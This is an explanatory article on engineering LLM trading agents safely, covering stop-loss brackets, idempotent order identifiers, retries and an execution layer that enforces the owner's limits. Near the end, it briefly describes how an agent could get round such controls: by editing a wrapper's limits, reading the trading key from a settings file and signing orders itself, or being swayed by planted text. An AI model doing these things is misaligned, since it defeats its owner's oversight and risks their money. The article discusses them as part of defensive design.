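Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, measured how much a bracket helps such agents. They work at DX Research Group (DXRG), which built and runs the platform they studied. Its users' agents closed 6,400 positions in Hyperliquid perpetuals between 8 June and 24 July 2026. Most accounts were paper accounts that started with $10,000 of imaginary money and traded at live prices. A few traded real money, and the analysis pools the two.

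The agents chose their exits poorly. Of all positions, 43% were up at least 3% at some point within 24 hours of entry, but about half of those closed at a loss. The 205 positions that ended in liquidation were 3.2% of the total but accounted for 74% of the gross loss.

Barton and colleagues compared these results with those from a fixed bracket of 2% and 4%. The bracket improved the average result by 39.0 basis points (0.39%) per position, with an interval from 21.3 to 56.5. They calculated the interval by day because positions opened on the same day share the same market. On the example agent's usual purchase, 39 basis points would be about $11.70. The comparison is paired, and a position cannot close both ways, so one result in each pair was presumably calculated from past prices.

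About 60% of the gain came from avoided liquidations. The 205 liquidated positions did 717 basis points better with the bracket. Spread over all 6,400 positions, this is

205 × 717 / 6,400 ≈ 23 basis points.

Without the liquidated positions, the gain was 16.6 basis points, with an interval from 2.1 to 30.8. This smaller figure applies better to the example account, because its long positions cannot be liquidated if the account stays within its owner's limits. The gain comes to about $5 on a $3,000 purchase.

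Barton and colleagues tried 16 exit policies on a fleet of trading agents. Eleven clearly improved on the agents' own exits, but none made the fleet profitable. The best lost 9.5 basis points a position, though its interval, from −25.1 to +8.2, includes zero, so it may have roughly broken even. Giving the most volatile quarter of positions wider stops made the results 68.9 basis points worse.

The operator studied its own system, which is a possible source of bias, but it reported that its fleet lost money and retracted three of its earlier findings. A more serious concern is that the simulated fills had no slippage, which makes stops look better than they would in live trading. The study is good evidence that a fixed exit beat the exits these agents chose, but weak evidence for the 2% and 4% levels, because it tested them on one set of positions over less than seven weeks. The study also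 found that written instructions did little to restrain risk, so the bracket has to be placed as an actual order.

### Positions that opened without a stop

During one 48-hour period on the DXRG platform, 24 of 35 newly opened positions had no protective trigger. The entries succeeded, but the requests for the triggers then hit a quota. The resulting error was non-retryable, so the positions stayed unprotected. If the bracket's average gain applied to these trades, losing it on 24 of 35 would have cost about 27 basis points a position.

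The same fault can occur on any exchange that accepts the entry and the stop in separate requests. Binance's futures exchange, for instance, takes stops and targets through a different part of its API from ordinary orders. The stop request can fail after the entry has filled, because of a quota, a lost connection or an invalid price. Bybit allows only 10 active conditional orders per contract, so a program that never clears its leftover stops could eventually be unable to place a new one.

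Barton and colleagues call for an atomic order path, in which the system accepts the entry and its protection together or refuses both. They describe this as the most valuable change suggested by their record, though they have not measured its effect. The reasoning is still sound, because the agent misses a possible trade when an entry is refused, whereas an entry without a stop leaves a risk that nobody chose and that the agent may not notice until its next turn.

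Bybit comes close to this by accepting a stop and a target in the same request as the entry. In its "partial" mode, it sizes these exits to the quantity that fills. The program still has to confirm that the exits exist, because Bybit's first reply means only that it has accepted the request.

Even when an exchange accepts the entry and exit orders together, the exits may take effect too late. On Hyperliquid, exits attached to an entry order normally become active only when the entry has filled completely. Suppose the example agent bids for 0.05 BTC and gets 0.03, and its program cancels the rest after 14 minutes. Hyperliquid then cancels the attached stop and target too, leaving the 0.03 BTC unprotected. The program has to place new exits for that position. A fill-or-kill entry avoids this problem because it either fills completely or not at all.

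Where the exchange does not accept the entry and the stop in one request, the program can sometimes place the stop first. Deribit allows a reduce-only stop before there is any position, because it checks the size only when the stop triggers. If the exchange refuses the stop, the program does not place the entry order. If the entry then fails, the stop has no position to close, and the program cancels it. This does not work on Paradex, which accepts a reduce-only order only when a position already exists.

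The remaining method is to enter first, place the stop at once and check that the exchange lists it. If the stop is still missing after a few seconds, the program should close the position with a reduce-only market order. In the example account, this costs about $0.50 in spread on 0.05 BTC, plus two taker fees if the entry was also a taker order. The program has to check for the stop and close the position without waiting for the model's next turn, which may be 15 minutes away.

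A stop-loss order can be in place and still fail when it triggers. Bybit does not reserve margin for conditional futures orders, and it cancels one if the account has too little margin when the order triggers. The "close on trigger" setting prevents this by cancelling or shrinking the account's other orders in similar contracts to free margin, so stop-losses on Bybit futures should have it switched on.

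## Client order identifiers and orders sent twice

The example agent's program sends an order to buy 0.05 BTC at 60,010 and has no reply after five seconds. The request may never have reached the exchange, or the exchange may have accepted the order and its reply got lost, in which case the account may already hold 0.05 BTC. The missing reply alone doesn't show which happened. If the program sends the order again, it may buy twice, but otherwise it may not buy at all. If the order was a stop-loss, not resending it may leave the position unprotected.

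An error message can also leave it unclear whether an order was placed. Alpaca, a US broker whose customers trade through an API, returns the code 504 when one of the systems behind it fails to respond in time. The order may still have been placed, so Alpaca tells customers to check its status and not to resend it blindly. In the Binance developer-forum thread *How is exclude duplicate order execution by API?*, a user reported sending an order, getting no response and sending it again, then finding later that Binance had executed both.

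A client order identifier is a label that the sender gives an order. The sender can use it to look up the order even if the exchange's reply, which contains the exchange's own order number, never arrives. Some exchanges also reject a second order with the same label, but many of them do so only while the first order is open.

### At most once, at least once

A program with at-most-once delivery sends each order only once, so it creates no duplicates but loses an order whenever a request gets lost. A program with at-least-once delivery repeats each request until it gets a reply, so all its orders eventually arrive, but some arrive more than once. No rule for sending can guarantee exactly one arrival over an unreliable connection.

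The usual solution is to send each order at least once and make repeats harmless at the exchange. The exchange stores the identifier of each order it accepts and creates no new order if a later request has the same identifier. This makes the request idempotent, meaning that sending it three times has the same effect as sending it once. Payment companies use the same method, and PayPal notes that a retry is safe only while the server stores the identifier.

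The number of duplicates from blind retries is easy to estimate. Assume that an agent sends 2,000 orders a month, that 0.5% of them time out, and that the exchange had accepted half of those. If the program resends every order that times out, the number of duplicates per month is

2,000 × 0.005 × 0.5 = 5.

A program that never resends would instead fail to place the five orders that did not arrive. The example agent would have to trade on about 70% of its turns to send 2,000 orders a month.

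In the example account, one duplicate order takes the position from 0.05 to 0.10 BTC. The owner allows 0.10 BTC, so a position-limit check would let the duplicate through. If the program notices the extra 0.05 BTC at once, selling it costs only the spread and fees.

The estimate assumes a single retry after each timeout, but in an outage the retries can time out too. If the exchange accepts four attempts but every reply is lost, the account ends up with 0.20 BTC, worth $12,002, which is twice what the owner allows. A cash account with $10,000 of buying power would cover only three of these $3,000.50 purchases, because open purchases count against buying power, according to Alpaca's *Placing Orders*.

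### A procedure for safe retries

The procedure below follows *Idempotency & retries*, a developer guide from the US broker tastytrade. It also includes making a written record of the order before sending it, as Velobot Wiki's *Order Idempotency & Duplicate-Order Prevention Playbook (FIX/API)* (2026) recommends. The wiki page is anonymous, but its reasoning on this point is easy to check.

1. Record the intended order, with its instrument, side, quantity and price, in storage that survives a crash.
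2. Derive an identifier for the order and save it in the same record.
3. Send the order with the identifier.
4. If the exchange clearly accepts or rejects the order, go to step 6. If it sends no reply or a server error, wait a few seconds and query the exchange for the identifier.
5. If the exchange has the order, do not resend it. If it doesn't, resend the same order under the same identifier and return to step 4. After a few attempts, stop and alert the owner.
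6. Record the outcome, including the quantity filled and the exchange's own order number.

The program has to record an order's identifier before sending the order, in case it crashes before the reply arrives. When it restarts and finds a record with no outcome, it can look up the order by its identifier. If it wrote the record only after the reply, a crash could leave it with no record of the order, and it might buy again on its next turn.

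A resent order keeps its original identifier because the first request may still arrive late. An exchange that checks identifiers can then recognise both requests as the same order, but would treat them as separate orders if the identifier had changed. The Velobot Wiki page forbids automatically resending an order under a new identifier while the state of the old order is unknown. It also forbids keeping identifier counters only in memory, since they restart after a crash and can repeat old identifiers.

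The weakness in step 5 is that a query that finds nothing does not prove that the order will never appear. The request may still be in transit, or the exchange's list may lag behind its matching engine. *Reliable WS Order Flow*, part of the documentation for the NexusTrader trading library, describes how the library handles this. If no acknowledgement arrives within five seconds, the library queries the exchange. It reports the order as confirmed if the query finds it and as unknown if it doesn't. After a lost connection, it also waits 700 milliseconds by default before treating an order missing from the exchange's list as closed.

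An expiry time on the request removes most of the remaining doubt. Hyperliquid's *Exchange endpoint* describes an optional field, expiresAfter, that sets the time after which the exchange rejects the request. If the program sends an order at 12:00:00 with an expiry of 12:00:05 and finds no record of it at 12:00:15, it can resend with little risk that the original will still arrive. Hyperliquid counts an expired request five times towards the sender's rate limit, so a very short expiry on a slow connection would use up the allowance. Kraken's deadline for new orders serves the same purpose.

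According to tastytrade, a program should retry only after network failures, server errors and refusals for sending too many requests, with a longer pause each time. Any other rejection means the request needs correcting.

### How exchanges treat a repeated identifier

Coinbase has the simplest rule for a program that retries. If an order reuses an identifier, the exchange returns the existing order instead of creating a new one, according to Coinbase's *Create Order*. The entry gives no time limit and does not restrict the rule to open orders, so a retry with the same identifier should be harmless even after the first order has filled.

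Several other exchanges check a new identifier only against open orders. Binance's *Trading endpoints* requires a spot order's identifier to be unique among open orders and allows reuse once the earlier order has filled. Kraken's *Client Order Identifiers* also requires uniqueness only among a client's open orders. WhiteBIT's *Client order ID* requires it only among open orders on the same market and allows reuse after a fill or a cancellation. Alpaca refuses an identifier that another active order is using.

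Binance refuses a repeated client order identifier only while the first order is open, so the check does not prevent duplicates in the common case of an order that fills on arrival. The example program sends a fill-or-kill order for 0.05 BTC, which fills within milliseconds, but the reply is lost. The program resends the order under the same identifier. Binance accepts it because the first order is no longer open, and the account ends up with 0.10 BTC. Binance would have refused the repeat if the first order had been a post-only bid still resting at 60,000.

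A user in the Binance forum thread ran into this after giving each order a unique identifier and expecting the exchange to refuse a repeat. Another participant pointed to the rule in the documentation and noted that a market order can fill within seconds, so the identifier does little to stop a repeated one. The thread's best advice was to follow the account's live stream of order updates rather than depend on the reply to the request.

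Such an exchange does not refuse every duplicate, so the query in step 4 has to cover finished orders as well as open ones. WhiteBIT, for example, provides executed orders through a separate history request. If the first order has already filled and the program searches only open orders, it will find nothing and send the order again, and the exchange will accept it.

Some brokers do not check for repeated identifiers. tastytrade lets customers attach an identifier and returns it with the order, but a repeated identifier does not stop a second order. The same is true of the reference field at Saxo Bank, a Danish broker. A program can still use the identifier to look for the first order before resending it.

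According to BitGo's *Place Order*, the crypto firm returns the original order when a repeat arrives over a WebSocket (a connection that stays open), but refuses the repeat with code 409 when it arrives as a separate web request. NexusTrader switches automatically to separate requests when its WebSocket is down, so a program built that way could receive both responses during one outage.

| Exchange or broker | Where the identifier must be unique | What happens to a duplicate |
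|---|---|---|
| Coinbase | No limit stated | Returns the first order |
| Hyperliquid | All of a user's orders, according to Chainstack | Refuses it |
| Binance (spot) | Open orders | Refuses it |
| Kraken | Open orders | Refuses it |
| Alpaca | Active orders | Refuses it |
| WhiteBIT | Open orders on the same market | Refuses it |
| BitGo | Open orders | Returns the first order or refuses the new one |
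| tastytrade, Saxo Bank | No requirement | Accepts it |

The Hyperliquid entry is less certain than the others because it comes from Chainstack, an outside infrastructure provider. Hyperliquid's own description of the order request lists the identifier as optional and gives its format, but includes no rule on duplicates. Okcoin, the sister exchange of OKX, also makes the identifier optional. A program that omits it has no identifier of its own to search for after a timeout. Where the rule on duplicates is unclear, the developer can test it by sending the same small order twice on a testnet.

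### FIX identifiers and signed messages

Many brokers and exchanges also accept orders through the Financial Information eXchange protocol (FIX), an older message standard common among professional traders. According to the Velobot Wiki, FIX's client identifier field, ClOrdID, must generally be unique at least within the trading day, but exchanges set their own rules. Kraken checks it against open orders and the current FIX session. The crypto exchange Gemini strongly recommends, but does not require, that it be unique among active orders, and Gemini's *Client supplied identifiers* mentions a date prefix as a common practice.

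A date prefix can cause a duplicate order in a market that never closes. If the code reads the date each time it sends, an order sent at 23:59:58 and resent at 00:00:03 will have two different identifiers. The code has to take the date from the saved record instead.

Hyperliquid has a second protection, independent of the client's identifier. Each signed request contains a nonce, a number that the signer may use only once. Hyperliquid's *Nonces and API wallets* explains that the exchange stores the 100 highest nonces for each signer and rejects any new request whose nonce has already been used or is lower than all 100. A program that saves the signed message and resends it unchanged therefore cannot place the order twice. But if the retry code signs the order again, it will normally use the current time as a new nonce, and the nonce check won't stop the duplicate.

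This protection can lapse because Hyperliquid may delete a signer's nonce history when the owner replaces the API wallet (the key that signs for the account) or when the wallet expires. Someone with a copy of an old signed order could then send it again. Hyperliquid strongly advises against reusing the address of an old API wallet.

### Fields that look like protection

An exchange may offer several fields for labelling an order but check only one of them for duplicates. Kraken has both a client order identifier and a "user reference", and an order can carry only one of them. Kraken does not require the user reference to be unique, because customers also use it to group orders. Putting an identifier in that field therefore does not protect against duplicate orders.

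Alpaca's API has a separate header called Idempotency-Key. According to Alpaca's *Standardized Idempotency-Key documentation on idempotent endpoints* (2026), repeating a request with the same key returns the original result, while using that key with a different request produces an error. This is stricter than returning the first order regardless of what the new request contains. The documentation lists operations such as transfers between accounts and requests to borrow shares for short sales, but not ordinary stock or crypto orders, so the program has to use the client order identifier for those.

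Comparing the requests matters because a program can reuse an identifier by mistake. If a faulty counter gives today's order for 0.05 BTC the same identifier as yesterday's, Coinbase returns yesterday's order and buys nothing. The program may then record a purchase that never happened, so it should compare the order number it gets back with those it has already recorded.

Length limits can create collisions too. Kraken accepts either a 128-bit identifier in a standard format (a UUID) or up to 18 characters of free text. The trading platform NautilusTrader generates longer identifiers, which its *truncate_cl_ord_id* shortens to the letter O and their last 17 characters. This preserves the counter at the end, where the identifiers differ most. Cutting off the end could give every order from the same second the same identifier. Hashing the full identifier to 128 bits avoids this problem and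 also fits Hyperliquid's format.

### Partial fills

The exchange may have filled part of an order when its reply gets lost. If a query shows that 0.03 of 0.05 BTC has filled and 0.02 is still open, the program should leave the order alone. Resending all 0.05 under a new identifier could take the position to 0.10 BTC if both orders fill.

If the exchange has cancelled the remaining 0.02, as it does with an immediate-or-cancel order, buying that amount requires a new order with its own record and identifier. Before sending it, code or the model should decide whether the purchase still makes sense at the current price.

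Fill reports can also arrive twice, because an exchange may resend messages after a dropped connection. If the program counts a fill of 0.03 BTC twice, it records a position of 0.06 BTC and may later try to sell more than it holds. In FIX, each report has its own identifier, ExecID. The Velobot Wiki page recommends storing the ExecIDs already processed and ignoring any report that repeats one.

### Changing an order that may have filled

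Replacing a resting order can also create a duplicate. For example, an agent has a bid for 0.05 BTC at 60,000 and wants to move it down to 59,950. The bid fills just before the cancellation arrives. If the program places the new bid anyway and the price keeps falling, the account buys 0.05 BTC twice.

Binance's combined cancel-and-replace request lets the sender choose whether Binance attempts the new order if the cancellation fails. Binance attempts it in the mode ALLOW_FAILURE but not in STOP_ON_FAILURE. Hyperliquid's request for modifying orders has a similar setting, always_place, which places the new order even if the cancellation failed. An agent meant to hold a single position should use STOP_ON_FAILURE on Binance and leave always_place off on Hyperliquid.

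STOP_ON_FAILURE does not cover partial fills. If 0.03 BTC of a 0.05 BTC order has filled, the cancellation of the remaining 0.02 succeeds, and a replacement for 0.05 can take the position to 0.08. Binance's ONLY_NEW option allows the cancellation only if the order's status is NEW, which excludes partly filled orders. With both options set, the whole request fails after a partial fill, and the program can then work out the right quantity.

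Amending an order can also change its identifier. According to Binance's reference entry, when a program reduces an order's quantity, the exchange gives the order a new random identifier unless the program sends the current one again. A later query under the old identifier may then find nothing, and a program that concludes the order doesn't exist would resend it while the original is still in the book. In FIX, the OrigClOrdID field links a replacement to the previous order.

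### Retries by a language model

Conventional code retries by running the same lines again with the same variables. A language model gets the timeout as text in its context and writes a new tool call. Pan points out in *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* that the new call may differ from the old one. The model may round a number differently, reword a note, or add a field. In the example account, the model might retry a purchase at 60,010 as a purchase at 60,012.

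Pan says that 15–30% of agents' tool calls are retried, but cites only unnamed industry reports. The figure also covers tools of all kinds, so it is not good evidence of how often trading agents repeat orders.

A crash can also cause a duplicate order. Some agent frameworks save each completed step and, after a crash, replay the run from the last saved point. If the exchange accepts an order and the program crashes before it saves the result, the replay sends the order again. Pan notes that such frameworks reduce this risk but do not eliminate it.

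Whether an identifier catches these repeats depends on where it comes from. The table compares three sources in two situations. In the first, the model retries its noon purchase but changes the price from 60,010 to 60,012. In the second, it deliberately buys another 0.05 BTC at 60,010 on its 12:15 turn.

| Source of the identifier | Retry at 60,012 | Second purchase at 12:15 |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | Same or new, depending on the model | Same or new, depending on the model |
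| Hash of the arguments | New, so the order can trade twice | Same, so the exchange may block it |
| Run and step | Same, as it should be | New, as it should be |

A model that writes its own order identifiers may give a retry a new identifier or give a new order an old one. After a timeout, the model may well write "btc-buy-2" because its context already contains "btc-buy-1", and the retry could then place the order a second time. It may also copy "btc-buy-1" from an old message when placing a new order, in which case Coinbase returns the previous day's order instead of creating a new one.

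A hash is a short code computed from the order's contents, so any change to the contents produces a different code. It works as an order identifier for software that repeats the order exactly when it retries. With a model, a changed retry would look like a new order, and a new order identical to an earlier one would look like a retry. Adding the time of the turn to the hash would allow the 12:15 purchase, but the change from 60,010 to 60,012 would still create a duplicate.

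Pan recommends building the identifier from the run, the step within the run, and the name of the tool. The example agent makes at most one purchase per turn, so its code could use the instrument and the turn's scheduled time. For noon on 2 November 2026 this gives "BTC-20261102-1200", which has 17 characters and fits Kraken's limit. The identifier then stays the same even if the model rewords its call several times within that turn.

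This design works only if a retry keeps the same run and step numbers. If the framework counts the model's second call for the same order as step 2, the retry gets a new identifier and the account buys twice. The same happens if a restarted run gets a new run number. The code therefore has to number the planned order before the first attempt and save that number. If an agent can place several orders in one turn, each needs its own number, or the exchange may treat a purchase of ether as a repeat of the purchase of bitcoin.

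### A local record of orders

Code can also stop many repeats before they reach the exchange. Pan describes a ledger, a database table with one row per identifier. Before sending an order, the tool inserts a row marked as pending, and the database rejects a second row with the same identifier. If two calls arrive a few milliseconds apart, only one can insert the row and send the order, and the other waits for that call's result. Checking the table first and writing to it afterwards would not be enough, because both calls could check before either had written.

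The ledger gives the same protection on every exchange, including those that check only open orders for duplicates. If the program crashes after sending an order but before recording the result, the row stays pending, and the program has to query the exchange to find out what happened to the order.

NexusTrader keeps such a local key separate from the identifier that the exchange receives. In its example, a strategy labels a purchase "entry:btc:long", and the library ignores further calls with that key. A fixed label works for one signal, but an agent that trades for weeks needs to add the turn or date to the key, or the library could ignore next week's purchase too.

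The tastytrade MCP server instead requires the model to request a dry run before each order. The dry run checks the order without placing it and returns a confirmation token. The token works once and only for those exact arguments, so the server rejects a repeated call or one whose quantity has changed since the dry run. A model that requests another dry run after a timeout can still send the order twice, because it receives a new, valid token.

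When a broker refuses an order because its identifier is a duplicate, code should recognise the refusal, look up the first order and return that order's status to the model instead. On a retry, Alpaca's message "client_order_id must be unique" usually means that the first order arrived and is still active. A model that takes the message literally would send the order again with a new identifier, and Alpaca would accept the duplicate.

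### Retries and second decisions

An identifier can only catch repeats of the same decision. Suppose the agent's purchase times out at noon, and the turn ends without a clear result. At 12:15 the program gives the model an account reading that does not yet include the purchase. The reading shows no position and the model still predicts that bitcoin will rise, so it orders 0.05 BTC. This order belongs to a new turn, so it gets a new identifier and passes every check for duplicates.

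The exchange cannot tell an order repeated by mistake from a deliberate second purchase. Pan suggests checking whether each proposed call is very similar in meaning to a recent one and, if so, asking for confirmation. This might suit emails or support tickets, but it is a poor test for orders because purchases of 0.05 and 0.5 BTC are almost identical as text, and an agent may have good reason to place the same order twice. Pan treats the method as a backstop because its similarity threshold is only a rule of thumb.

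A stricter rule works better for trading. While the outcome of any order in an instrument is unknown, the code blocks new orders that would enlarge the position in that instrument. It can still allow cancellations and reduce-only exits. In the example, the 12:15 purchase would have to wait until the program had confirmed the outcome of the noon order. The agent may miss a trade during a long outage, but that is usually a smaller loss than an undetected, unintended position.

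The tool's reply should also not encourage the model to try again. A plain "timeout" leaves the model to decide what to do. If the tool finishes its query before it replies, it can report that the account bought 0.05 BTC, that it bought nothing, or that the status is unknown and new purchases are on hold.

### Asking for a position instead of a trade

Many second decisions become harmless if the model states the position it wants and leaves the order to code. Instead of "buy 0.05 BTC", the model writes "hold 0.05 BTC". With T as the target, P as the current position and O as the unfilled quantity of open orders (positive for purchases and negative for sales), the code sends an order for

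q = T − P − O.

It buys if q is positive, sells if q is negative and does nothing if q is zero. Once the account holds 0.05 BTC, the model can repeat "hold 0.05 BTC" on every turn without causing another purchase. The table shows the calculation for a target of 0.05 BTC, assuming all orders eventually fill.

| What has happened | Position read | Open orders read | New order | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
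| No order yet | 0 | 0 | Buy 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First order filled | 0.05 | 0 | None | 0.05 |
| 0.03 filled, 0.02 open | 0.03 | 0.02 | None | 0.05 |
| 0.03 filled, rest cancelled | 0.03 | 0 | Buy 0.02 | 0.05 |
| First order filled, reading out of date | 0 | 0 | Buy 0.05 | 0.10 |
| First order still in flight | 0 | 0 | Buy 0.05 | 0.10 |

The code fails in the last two rows, where it buys again because the exchange has received or will receive a purchase that the readings do not show. Subtracting every order that lacks a reply is not a safe fix. If such an order has filled and the position reading already includes it, the code counts it twice, calculates 0.05 − 0.05 − 0.05 = −0.05, and sells the position it was supposed to hold.

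Even fresh readings of the position and the open orders can disagree if the program takes them at different moments. If a buy order for 0.05 BTC fills between the two readings, a program that reads the position first finds zero in both and buys again. A program that reads the open orders first counts the 0.05 BTC twice and sells the apparent excess. The program should take both figures from a single snapshot if the exchange offers one. Otherwise it can repeat the readings until they agree with its own record of fills.

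A persistent error in reading the position is worse than a brief delay. On Hyperliquid, an API wallet only signs orders, and the positions belong to the main account's address. Querying the API wallet's address returns an empty result, which Hyperliquid describes as a common pitfall. An agent with this bug and a target of 0.05 BTC would read a position of zero on every turn and buy another 0.05 BTC. After 96 purchases in a day, it would hold 4.8 BTC worth $288,048, a leverage of about 29, unless a limit stopped it first. Code can catch the bug on the second turn, because a position of zero contradicts the fill it recorded on the first.

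Target positions don't protect against a wrong number. If the agent writes "hold 0.5 BTC" instead of "hold 0.05 BTC", the order is still ten times too large. Targets also work only if nothing else trades in the account. If the owner buys 0.02 BTC by hand, the agent will sell it the next time it calculates an order.

Orders that the code calculates from the current position still need identifiers, because they can time out like any other order. Some exchanges check identifiers only against open orders, so they refuse a repeat only while the first order is open. Once it has filled, an up-to-date position reading reduces the next calculated order to zero. Neither method prevents a second purchase between the fill and the updated reading, so the code has to wait until it knows the outcome of the first order before sending another.

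## An execution layer between the model and the exchange

Many safeguards need code that runs whatever the model writes. Something has to set the post-only flag, confirm that a stop exists, number each order, and hold back new purchases while the outcome of an earlier one is unknown. An execution layer puts this code in one place between the model and the exchange, and adds the owner's limits on size, price, frequency and loss. It has three defining properties:

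- The model can only submit proposals. A proposal is a structured statement of a trade that the model wants, and it has no effect until code accepts it.
- The checks are ordinary code that gives the same answer to the same input.
- Only this code holds the trading key, so the model has no other way to send an order.

An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly compares this design to an operating system. To change the machine's state, an ordinary program must send a request to the kernel, the system's privileged core, which checks the request before carrying it out.

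US brokers already have to run checks of this kind. As *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) explains, SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers that provide market access to block orders above preset credit or capital thresholds and orders whose price or size looks erroneous. But the broker's thresholds need not match what the owner of a $10,000 account can afford to lose.

### Prompts, second models and wrappers

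A rule in the prompt, such as "never hold more than 0.10 BTC", is only text in the model's context. If the model ignores it, the order still goes out. Wang and Saxena found this weakness in tasty-agent, an open-source options-trading agent. Its only confirmation requirement is an instruction to the model, and its order tool places a live trade on a single call.

A second model acting as risk manager can notice problems that no formula covers, such as a purchase that contradicts the news cited for it. But it may approve an order on one run and refuse the same order on the next, so *Type-Checked Compliance* calls it unsuitable as a safety filter. A planted headline can also mislead both the trading model and the risk manager. It is safer to let a model refuse orders but never approve them. In alpaca-options-agent, another system that Wang and Saxena scored, code first selects trades that satisfy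 the limits, and the model can only decline them.

*Type-Checked Compliance* instead writes the limits as axioms in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs, so that the proof for an oversized order fails. For a comparison as simple as $30,005 against $4,000, ordinary code is just as reliable. A proof might help more when many rules interact.

Some prototypes use a model to translate written policies into executable limits. Xia and colleagues warn that this step makes a supposedly deterministic layer unpredictable. The problem is manageable if the model writes the code once, a person reviews it, and the code stays fixed. If the model translates the policy again for each order, the checks may change between orders.

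A tool wrapper, the function that turns a model's call into an order, comes closest to an execution layer, but it falls short if the agent can edit or bypass it. Many agents can run commands on their computer, so they could raise a limit in the wrapper's file, or find the key in a settings file and sign an order themselves. Other wrappers don't apply their limits to every order. Webull's MCP server includes limits on notional and quantity, but Wang and Saxena found that its option-order checks never call them. They count 10 of 22 systems that can place orders as having a pre-trade limit outside the model, and 7 more as having a limit that the agent can clear or disable.

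### Where the key lives

The agent's process must not be able to read the trading key. The layer can run under a separate user account on the same computer, or on another machine, and accept nothing from the agent except proposals. The key should also stay out of the model's context, since the model can repeat anything in it.

O'Reilly's article recommends sending even data requests through the layer. The layer fetches the quote and the account's position, then gives the model a fixed snapshot. This keeps every key away from the agent and leaves a record of what data the model received and when.

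Jackson's *mandate* (2026), an open-source agent that traded options on an Alpaca paper account, keeps the credentials in a file that the agent never reads. To protect the limits, the owner signs the caps, the checking code, the list of permitted tools and the written strategy. If any of these changes without a new signature, the next run loses its trading permissions. Jackson notes that anyone with the signing key can approve whatever they like, so the key must also be out of the agent's reach.

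### Parsing the proposal

A proposal from the example agent has six fields: instrument, side, quantity, limit price, purpose (open or close), and the number of the snapshot the model used. The layer checks the proposal against a schema, which lists the required fields and the values each may take. It rejects a proposal with a missing field, a quantity that is not a positive number, or a field the schema does not list, such as the invented "force_execution=True" in O'Reilly's article. *Agentic Quantitative Trading*, a survey by Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2026), notes that such strict checks can also block useful output that does not fit the expected format.

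Schema validation does not catch a number that is valid but wrong. In the O'Reilly article's main example, an agent misreads a decimal separator and turns 15.500 ETH into 15,500 ETH. Both quantities fit the schema. At the example's price, 15.5 ETH cost about $40,000 and 15,500 ETH about $40 million, so only the second order exceeds a $50,000 limit.

How the code checks a limit also matters, because some parsers accept the value NaN ("not a number"), which is neither above nor below any limit. Code that refuses orders above $4,000 therefore lets NaN through, while code that accepts only orders of $4,000 or less refuses it.

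### The checks as formulas

Suppose the model proposes to buy 0.5 BTC at 60,010. The layer fetched the snapshot at 12:00:00, when the quote was 60,000 bid and 60,010 ask. The proposal arrives at 12:01:30, and a fresh quote shows 60,300 bid and 60,310 ask. The account holds no bitcoin, has made one purchase in the past 24 hours, and has $9,940 in equity after a peak of $10,000.

The table uses the following symbols:

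- t is the current time and t₀ the time of the snapshot.
- m is the current midpoint and m₀ the midpoint in the snapshot.
- q is the proposed quantity and p its limit price.
- P is the current position and B the unfilled quantity of open buy orders.
- n is the number of purchases in the past 24 hours.
- E is the current equity and Eₘₐₓ its peak.

| Check | Accept a purchase only if | Limit | This proposal |
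|---|---|---|---|
| Data age | t − t₀ is within the limit | 30 seconds | 90 seconds: refuse |
| Price drift | abs(m − m₀) / m₀ is within the limit | 2% | 0.50%: pass |
| Instrument | it is on the permitted list | BTC perpetual | BTC perpetual: pass |
| Price collar | abs(p − m) / m is within the limit | 1% | 0.49%: pass |
| Notional | q × p is within the limit | $4,000 | $30,005: refuse |
| Exposure | P + B + q is within the limit | 0.10 BTC | 0.50 BTC: refuse |
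| Frequency | n + 1 is within the limit | 6 a day | 2: pass |
| Cumulative loss | (Eₘₐₓ − E) / Eₘₐₓ is within the limit | 4% | 0.6%: pass |

The age, drift and loss limits are example settings from O'Reilly's article. The collar and frequency limits are illustrative. The notional and exposure limits come from the example account's owner, and the permitted list contains the one contract the account trades.

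The execution layer should run every check on an order even after one fails. Suppose the model submits an order for 0.5 BTC, ten times the usual size, using a stale quote. If the layer stopped when the data-age check failed, the log would show only the stale quote, and the model could submit the same quantity again with a fresh one.

Each check should use the layer's own data where possible, because a time or price written by the model may be wrong. The design in O'Reilly's article also refuses proposals with a stated confidence below 0.85. This check is weak because the model writes the number and planted text can raise it.

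The right age limit for a proposal depends on the model's speed. Wang and Saxena found that all 15 academic designs they reviewed had inference delays, which can lead to stale prices and late stop-losses. A model that takes 40 seconds to answer would fail a 30-second limit every time. Its owner could allow two minutes and tighten the limit on price drift, but the layer should still reject the proposal if the position has changed since the snapshot.

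### Counting open orders and other exposure

The exposure check includes open orders because they can still fill. Suppose the account holds 0.05 BTC and has two open orders, one to buy 0.05 BTC and one to sell 0.05 BTC at 61,000. The model proposes buying another 0.05 BTC. A check that adds only the proposed order to the current position gets 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 and accepts the order. A check that offsets the open purchase against the open sale also gets 0.10. But if the price falls, both purchases can fill while the sale does not, leaving the account with 0.15 BTC. The formula in the table counts the open purchase but not the open sale, so the check rejects the proposed order.

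The layer should count an order whose outcome is unknown as open in full. If the order has already filled, the layer may count it twice and refuse a purchase that was within the limit. Refusing that purchase usually costs less than exceeding the limit.

Two proposals can also exceed the limit together even if each one passes its own check. If the account holds 0.05 BTC and two proposals to buy 0.05 BTC arrive at once, each check can calculate a total of 0.10 BTC, but filling both orders would bring it to 0.15 BTC. The layer has to process one proposal at a time for each account and record an accepted order as open before it checks the next proposal.

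An account with several instruments also needs limits on total exposure. Xia and colleagues give the example of holding no more than 10% of a portfolio in any single stock. They also describe value-at-risk limits, which cap the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only, say, 1% of days. Estimating that loss requires a statistical model of prices, whereas the formulas above use only the order, the account and a quote.

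### Frequency, loss and exits

The frequency check does not use the position, so it still works when the position is misread. An agent that queries the wrong address and always reads a position of zero passes the exposure check on every turn. A limit of six purchases a day stops it at 0.30 BTC instead of 4.8 BTC, though that is still three times what the owner allows.

*Execution Is the New Attack Surface* (Borjigin, Stadnyk and colleagues, 2026) also sets a pause between orders, by default 60 seconds in volatile markets and 120 seconds in extreme ones. This would stop a rapid loop of orders but not an agent that buys every 15 minutes.

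The cumulative-loss check blocks new purchases but does not close an existing position. If the account holds 0.10 BTC, a $4,000 fall in bitcoin's price costs it $400, or 4% of its peak equity. If the price falls further, the position keeps losing money unless a stop closes it. The loss calculation must adjust for deposits and withdrawals, or a $1,000 withdrawal would look like a 10% loss.

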